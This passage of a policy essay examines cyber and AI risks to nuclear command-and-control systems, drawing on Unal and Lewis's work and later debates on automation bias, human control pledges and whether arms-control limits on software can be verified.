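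States have shown interest in this kind of operation. During the Cold War, the United States had a programme called Canopy Wing to disrupt Soviet command systems. Warsaw Pact officials who learned of it from spies said it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". More recently, press reports said that the United States had interfered with North Korean missile tests. Investigators found British, American and South Korean parts in the debris of a rocket North Korea launched in 2012, so sabotage through suppliers was at least conceivable. Lindsay rates this kind of pairing, between a state with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences and a strong nuclear power with skilled hackers, as the most dangerous.

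### What Unal and Lewis recommend

Unal and Lewis want cyber resilience, which means that a system should keep working, and deserve its users' trust, even after an attack has got past its defences. Their proposals include:

- more time for decisions, and more people involved in them
- backup components, with both digital and analogue routes for command and control
- security built in from the design stage, including checks on suppliers
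- exercises in which the leaders themselves take part, not their deputies
- hotlines for cyber incidents, and possibly a cybersecurity team on submarine patrols.

These measures would help with different dangers. Extra time is most useful against a false warning, because other evidence may expose it. It does little against secret sabotage, because the victim doesn't know there is anything to check. Backups are useful only if the same intrusion can't reach them, as the sensor calculation shows. A second computer running the same software may have the same flaw, so an analogue link is more useful than another digital copy. Lindsay also favours mixing different kinds of equipment, but warns that this makes systems harder to integrate.

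There is some evidence that testing works. In 1997 the US National Security Agency (NSA) ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver, which showed that hackers could get into military telecommunications with commercial software. The armed forces then installed intrusion detectors and identified a real attack within months. The exercise wasn't specifically about nuclear command, but most of the other proposals have weaker evidence behind them.

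Hotlines depend on both sides telling the truth. If a third party has faked a missile attack, both governments have good reason to clear it up quickly. But a government that has planted software in its rival's network is unlikely to admit it during a crisis. Lindsay is similarly sceptical of cyber arms control, because states that rely on deception would have to promise not to use it.

Unal and Lewis describe a conflict of interest inside governments. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in common software can tell the manufacturer, which makes everyone safer, including the agency's adversaries. It can also keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign systems, but then its own country's weapons may stay exposed to anyone else who finds it. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which Unal and Lewis link to North Korean hackers, used tools that had leaked from the NSA. Unal and Lewis call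 for closer cooperation between defence departments and the private sector, but offer no rule for deciding which flaws an agency may keep secret.

### How strong is the case?

Unal and Lewis show convincingly that nuclear weapons systems have many possible weaknesses, but they show much less about how likely anyone is to exploit them. They acknowledge that their account of command systems relies mainly on American information, and some of the incidents they cite are thinly sourced. They rely on technology news sites for a claimed hack of German Patriot missiles in Turkey in 2015, and on a newspaper article by Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, for internet-related weaknesses in Minuteman missile silos.

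Lewis and Unal call attempted cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems relatively likely, and increasingly so, but say the probabilities are hard to quantify. These claims are compatible, but an attempted attack may fail, and a successful one may not lead to a launch. They were more careful on this point in 2017, when they conceded that technical defences, air gaps and training might prove adequate to prevent any serious effect.

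They also decline to rank the ways an attacker could get in, arguing that any one of them could compromise a whole system. That is a reason to take them all seriously, but a defence ministry with a limited budget still has to decide what to fix first. In June 2017, a study group convened by NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear risks, took the more practical approach of analysing the four scenarios it thought would have the worst consequences.

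Their count of scenarios also needs correcting. They say that nine nuclear-armed states yield "at a minimum" 18 scenarios with an aggressor and a defender, but this counts each state only once in each role. If any of the nine can attack any of the other eight, there are 9 × 8 = 72 pairs, before including terrorists or criminals. Many of these pairs, such as Britain and France, are far-fetched, which is another reason to rank the scenarios.

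Futter thinks that cyber threats complicate nuclear command without fundamentally transforming it, and that talk of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" is probably overblown. His view is closer to that of Unal and Lewis than it sounds, since they also say that technology aggravates old risks. But Futter uses "cyber" very broadly, to include badly written software and human error as well as hacking. His definition would cover the faulty chip of 1980, so comparing estimates of the danger requires checking what each author counts.

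Lewis and Unal disagree more clearly with Lindsay about who could carry out an attack. They wrote that cyber technology gives small states and terrorist groups unparalleled opportunities for high-impact attacks. Lindsay thinks non-state groups are unlikely to have much ability to attack nuclear command. An attacker would need years of reconnaissance and detailed knowledge of one country's equipment and routines, and would want nuclear weapons of its own in case the operation failed. The Stuxnet case supports Lindsay's view. He considers all 21 of his scenarios very unlikely, and only four plausible, but argues that even a slight increase in the chance of nuclear war matters.

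If conventional and nuclear forces share a network, a cyberattack meant to hinder a conventional war could look like preparation for a nuclear one. Unal and Lewis say little about this danger, though others emphasise it. UNIDIR's *The Cyber–Nuclear Nexus* (2023) describes growing concern about such entanglement, and American officials have discussed linking conventional and nuclear command systems more closely.

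Official evidence from the United States shows that the government takes the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how secure the government's systems are. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the American NC3 system consists of an estimated 250 systems, many of which the Pentagon is replacing. Sustaining and modernising them is expected to cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. The law requires a yearly assessment of their cyber resilience, and Congress ordered an independent review of whether cyber and other risks could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent use of nuclear weapons.

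Replacing old equipment could fix known weaknesses and create new ones. In an audit summarised in HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*, officials said that current American warheads contain little vulnerable information technology because they are old. Warheads due after 2030 may contain more. This supports Unal and Lewis's point about digital parts, but it also means that some of the danger they described in 2018 had not yet arisen.

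On 12 January 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General opened an audit of whether the Pentagon is effectively reducing cyber risks to its high-risk nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, according to the office's *Project Announcement* (2026). Outsiders may learn little from the result, because the office classified its entire earlier report on whether the Pentagon could keep command of its nuclear forces after a nuclear attack, according to the public notice for *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025). NC3 reliability figures from tests are also secret, and the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* found it unclear how the military measures performance under cyberattack.

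## What does AI add to the danger, and what would Lewis have governments do?

Unal and Lewis's 2018 study is mainly about hackers and has only about a page on AI. They thought AI could help defend nuclear weapons systems against cyberattack but would also make those systems more complex and lead people to trust wrong answers in new ways. They concluded that humans must stay responsible for the decisions. Several nuclear powers have since said much the same about the order to launch. The harder question in 2025 and 2026 has been about the period before that order, when software may determine what the person giving it sees.

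### Automation bias, delegation and patching

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without questioning it. Unal and Lewis apply the term to machines as well as people. If a radar program wrongly reports three missiles and an assessment program accepts the report without checking it, the error can reach a general before any person has looked at it.

An officer can check every alarm on paper and still add very little. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning program raises 100 false alarms, and that an officer who examines an alarm properly is fooled 5 per cent of the time. If the officer examines them all, 5 get through. But if the program has usually been right, or time is short, the officer may accept 80 of them at a glance and examine only the other 20. The number that gets through is then

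80 + 20 × 0.05 = 81

In both cases a government could truthfully say that a human had approved every warning. Unal and Lewis's remedy is rigorous monitoring by sceptical people, helped by algorithms that can analyse the data critically. The algorithms help only if they make different mistakes from the program they check; otherwise the officer could over-trust both.

Unal and Lewis also worried that states would delegate decisions to systems that learn from experience instead of following prewritten instructions. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has a reason to do this, because a machine could retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built a backup command system called Perimeter. A retired colonel of the Russian missile forces said it was never fully automatic and a crew still had to carry out the launch order, though outsiders believed it would respond to an attack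 automatically. Unal and Lewis didn't know how automated Russia's system is now.

Their other Russian example is an autonomous submarine, which the Pentagon called Kanyon, and they wrongly describe it as able to launch ballistic missiles. The weapon, now better known as Poseidon, is a very large torpedo that would carry its own nuclear warhead to a coastal target. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile either, but it flies for about half an hour, whereas this torpedo could travel for days with nobody aboard to reconsider.

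Patching is a less dramatic problem. Old software is insecure, and in 2017, for example, the press reported that the control room of Britain's new aircraft carrier used a version of Windows XP, although the Ministry of Defence said its systems were up to date. But adding digital parts to an old weapons system changes a system that has already been tested for safety, and Unal and Lewis thought this would probably alter its resilience and integrity.

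Retesting a warning system is difficult because the failures that matter are so rare. Suppose a ministry wants to be 95 per cent confident that a program raises a false alarm on no more than one day in 10,000. From live operation alone, it would need about 30,000 days without a false alarm, since

(1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.05

That is 82 years, and any substantial update would put the earlier record in doubt. Engineers can replay old sensor data much faster, but nearly all of it comes from peacetime.

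Unal and Lewis based their conclusion about human responsibility on the historical near misses, which they took as evidence that human judgement is vital for reducing misunderstandings. Human judgement is useful because a person can reject a computer's warning. Petrov could do so because he knew things the warning didn't reflect. An officer who knows only what the software displays is much less of a safeguard.

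### What Lewis has said about AI since 2018

Lewis appears to have said little in public about AI since then. In her 2022 interview with the Wilson Center, she said that she and her colleagues were working with Imperial College London on an AI-based model of nuclear decision-making and developing a game from it. Using AI as a research tool fits her interest in complexity, but it doesn't show whether she thinks armed forces should use AI in command systems.

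Her 2025 article with Zia Mian doesn't discuss AI. The closest thing to a later position is a paragraph in *Update to the 2023 report of the Scientific Advisory Group* (2025), written by the advisory group she co-chaired for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). The group welcomed an agreement between the American and Chinese presidents on human control, saying it could prevent some new nuclear risks. Because the text is the group's, it is only limited evidence of Lewis's own opinion. Others at Chatham House have written about AI at more length.

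### Would AI give leaders more time?

The most hopeful argument for AI in early warning is that it could give leaders more time, which Lewis and her co-authors have wanted since 2014. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that a model can take in more sensor data than a person and find patterns in it faster. If software cut a five-minute assessment to two minutes, a president would have three more minutes to think, and perhaps to phone the other side.

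Parke (2023), a campaigner for abolishing nuclear weapons, expects the opposite. She thinks AI will shorten the time to decide even if militaries use it only in sensors and targeting. Both outcomes are possible. The missile's flight time sets the deadline, so faster analysis should leave more time to decide. But a military might redesign its procedures around the faster software and expect an answer sooner. Parke also thinks AI will make nuclear weapons harder to hide. If submarines became easier to find, that would weaken a president's best reason for waiting, which is that the submarines would survive a first strike.

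Messmer's optimism is conditional. She distinguishes rules-based software, which applies fixed rules consistently, from neural networks, which learn patterns from examples and whose reasoning is hard to explain. I think explainability matters more than consistency here, since engineers can usually make a trained network repeat its answer to identical data. If nobody can say why a network reported an attack, an officer with a few minutes to respond has little basis for challenging the report. Rules-based software isn't safe either. The Soviet system that mistook sunlight for missiles in 1983 was not a modern neural network.

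The lack of training data is a more basic problem. Messmer points out that there is little data from nuclear crises, and that each crisis depends heavily on its history and the states involved. There is no real data on a nuclear missile attack, the event that matters most, because none has ever happened. Engineers would have to train a network on simulated attacks, and it might learn patterns that exist only in the simulation.

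The evidence on how well humans supervise automated systems is better, though it comes from conventional weapons. Messmer cites the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were in the loop. Parke quotes the psychologist John Hawley, who concluded in 2017 that humans are "very poor at meeting the monitoring and intervention demands" of supervising such systems. The comparison is inexact, because a president has minutes to react and a Patriot crew may have only seconds. But it is hard to see why a president, who has probably never handled a real warning before, would be much better at overruling the machine.

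Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, separates the risks of a state's own AI from those of an adversary's. An adversary could use AI to interfere with command systems, feed disinformation to decision-makers, or threaten the survival of nuclear forces. A government that bans AI from its own command centre is therefore still exposed to a fake video of an enemy mobilising, and might even want AI to help detect the fake.

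The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2025 that participants in a workshop believed AI was already present in parts of NC3. This is informed opinion, not proof, and the participants may have meant anything from maintenance scheduling to missile warning. In September 2026 NTI called for new fail-safe reviews, in which a state examines its own safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. These reviews are among the easier proposals to adopt because a state can carry them out without trusting anyone else.

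### What the nuclear powers have promised

The United States, Britain and France have all said that humans will control the use of their nuclear weapons. Highfield reports in *AI can’t be trusted with nuclear weapons* that Paul Dean, a State Department official, restated the American commitment, mentioned the French and British ones, and called on Russia and China to join them. China partly did so in November 2024, when Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia doesn't appear to have made a comparable pledge.

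In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Weapons* (2025), the British defence minister Lord Coaker said that only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of the country's nuclear weapons, and that the government does not discuss detailed command and control matters. His answer does not address how software might shape the advice the Prime Minister receives.

The American policy review of 2022 went further, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. But even a human who only glances at the screen counts as in the loop. In 2025 RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, published a commentary arguing that agreements must go beyond this vague phrase, because AI is dangerous even as an adviser. In October 2026 Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* whether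 a human who bases a decision on information filtered by AI is a real safeguard.

The answer probably depends on what else that human can see. A promise that no launch decision will rest on AI-processed data alone would be more useful than a promise to keep a human in the loop. Officers would then need at least one source that the software hadn't filtered, such as a separate radar display, and time to look at it. This applies the logic of dual phenomenology to software as well as sensors.

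Others want a ban. A House of Lords committee urged the British government to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications, according to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*. Such a ban would rule out the early-warning uses that Messmer thinks could help. APLN (2026), an Asia-Pacific network on nuclear policy, reported that an assembly of Nobel laureates and others called in July 2026 for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into these systems. Governments would still have to settle what counts as reckless.

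Diplomacy on military AI is at an early stage. The UN Secretary-General published his first report on the subject in 2025, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

### Preventing use comes first

Lewis wants to abolish nuclear weapons, but she told the Wilson Center's interviewer that preventing their use matters more to her than disarmament. She saw disarmament as one way to ensure that nobody uses them, but said that governments that possess the weapons have to acknowledge the risks before they will consider giving them up.

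In her article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, written during the war in Ukraine, Lewis compared managing nuclear relations to preparing for the weather. It is easy in calm conditions, but being ready for the storm matters most. She thinks leaders were wrong to lose interest in arms control when relations were good, and so had few working treaties left when Russia invaded Ukraine. She wanted the next phase of disarmament to focus on preventing the use of nuclear weapons "either by accident or design".

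There are good reasons to handle nuclear, conventional, space and cyber security together, as Lewis proposes. An attack on a satellite in a conventional war could blind a nuclear warning system, and so could a hacker. But putting everything into one negotiation would let a dispute about any part block the rest. Lewis has seen something like this happen. After the test-ban talks, diplomats in Geneva treated a treaty on fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, as the necessary next step. The treaty made no progress, and she says other work didn't get done as a result. So the sensible version of her proposal is to analyse the fields together but negotiate on whichever part is ready.

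In 2025 the advisory group made narrower proposals. It suggested research on how nuclear exercises could lead to inadvertent use, more notification of such exercises, and a moratorium on them during crises in the regions concerned. Lewis and Mian summarise the proposals in their article, which also reprints the group's statement on the 80th anniversary of the bomb. In the statement, the group asks scientists to help develop ways to verify disarmament, and recalls a 1995 appeal in which Hans Bethe, a leading physicist of the Manhattan Project, asked scientists to stop working on new nuclear weapons.

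No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, so the treaty can't regulate how those states use AI. Part of Lewis's answer is that opinion can change with time. She conceded in 2022 that the treaty may have come too early, but she remembered officials who opposed the test ban in the 1990s and claimed a decade later that they had always supported it. That could happen again, though giving up nuclear weapons is a much bigger step for the nuclear powers than a test ban.

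### The case for deterrence

Defenders of deterrence would say that Lewis gives too little weight to the wars that nuclear weapons may have prevented. She partly accepts this for the Cold War, when the superpowers' ability to destroy each other made them more serious about avoiding all-out war. Her interviewer also raised the argument that Putin invaded Ukraine but has never attacked the Baltic states, which, unlike Ukraine, are NATO members.

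Lewis replied that the Baltic states were very worried and didn't necessarily think they were protected. Earlier in the interview she had argued that nuclear deterrence is part of general deterrence, so if general deterrence failed in Ukraine, everything failed. That argument isn't convincing, because NATO had not promised to defend Ukraine with nuclear weapons, so the invasion doesn't show that its promise to defend Estonia is worthless. But peace in Estonia doesn't prove that nuclear weapons prevented an attack. NATO's conventional forces may have been enough, or Russia may never have planned to attack.

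Her argument that democracies can't credibly threaten nuclear use also has a weakness. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 points from seizing some territory and lose 1,000 in a nuclear reply. The attack stops being worthwhile once the chance of that reply exceeds

10 / 1,000 = 1 per cent

A threat that is probably a bluff could therefore still deter. But the same arithmetic supports Lewis's concern about accidents. If keeping the weapons ready adds a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 points by mistake, the expected loss is 10 points, which cancels out a benefit of 10. Settling the dispute would require knowing how much war deterrence prevents and how much accidental risk it creates, but the advisory group says that the available data don't allow meaningful estimates of the risk of nuclear use in an actual conflict.

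Unal and Lewis thought that reducing cyber risks could appeal to both supporters and sceptics of deterrence, because a compromised command system also undermines deterrence. The same reasoning applies to unreliable AI. The two groups disagree about measures that slow a launch, such as storing warheads away from missiles, because supporters of prompt retaliation regard speed as part of the deterrent.

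### Can anyone inspect software?

The hardest objection to arms control for AI is that inspectors cannot count programs as they count missiles. Missile silos are visible from space, but a program can be copied in seconds and deleted before a visit, and the same code may have harmless uses. States would also be reluctant to show inspectors the software in their command systems, because that would help an enemy attack it. Chatham House's 2023 expert comment *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* argued more generally that nuclear technology and AI are too different for the system of controls on one to work for the other.

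Suppose a state has 100 sites, 10 of which break a treaty, and inspectors visit 20 at random. If they always recognise a violation, they have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the violation is a piece of software that they recognise only 5 per cent of the time, their chance falls to about 10 per cent. Even if they visited all 100 sites, they would have only a 40 per cent chance.

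Lewis's work on the test ban suggests a way around part of the problem, although she doesn't seem to have applied it to AI. Some campaigners objected to the ban because weapons designers could still simulate tests on computers. Lewis found this kind of purism annoying, since every treaty is a compromise and should be judged by whether it makes the world better. Seismometers can detect explosions but not simulations, and the test ban prohibits only the explosions.

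Governments could similarly limit the weapons and launch equipment around the software. If a state stores its warheads apart from its missiles, it can't launch within minutes on a program's advice, however bad the program is, and inspectors have some chance of checking where the warheads are. Inspectors could also confirm that a launch centre has keys that two people must turn, but not that the wiring makes those keys necessary. They still couldn't tell whether AI had filtered a president's information, but these limits would give people longer to discover that the information was wrong. However, moving warheads back to their missiles in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack.

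Technical work begun before any negotiation may also produce better methods. Lewis credits an international group of scientific experts with much of the groundwork for verifying the test ban. According to Mian and Kütt's *Key Findings and Recommendations from the TPNW Scientific Advisory Group* (2025), the UN General Assembly asked in December 2024 for states' views on creating a similar group for nuclear disarmament. That group would study the elimination of weapons programmes, but governments could set up another to study what inspectors can learn about a command system without seeing its code.

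Until such methods exist, most promises about AI will depend on trust and on what each side's intelligence services can find out. Lewis praised the United States for publishing data on its strategic forces even after Russia had stopped cooperating under New START, the treaty that limited both countries' arsenals. A government could also publish its general rules for AI in its command system without revealing the code. Messmer likewise suggests that leaders make unilateral statements if they can't agree on a joint one, though she would like the Xi–Biden agreement to cover all the nuclear-armed states.

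Any wider version of that agreement on human control should bind each state as soon as it signs, without waiting for all nine nuclear-armed states. The test ban treaty is still not in force because its negotiators required ratification by a list of named countries, including North Korea, before it could take effect. Some supporters thought this requirement would strengthen the treaty, but Lewis says the treaty's opponents understood that it amounted to a veto. She held a meeting to discuss the problem, but it came too late to change anything.
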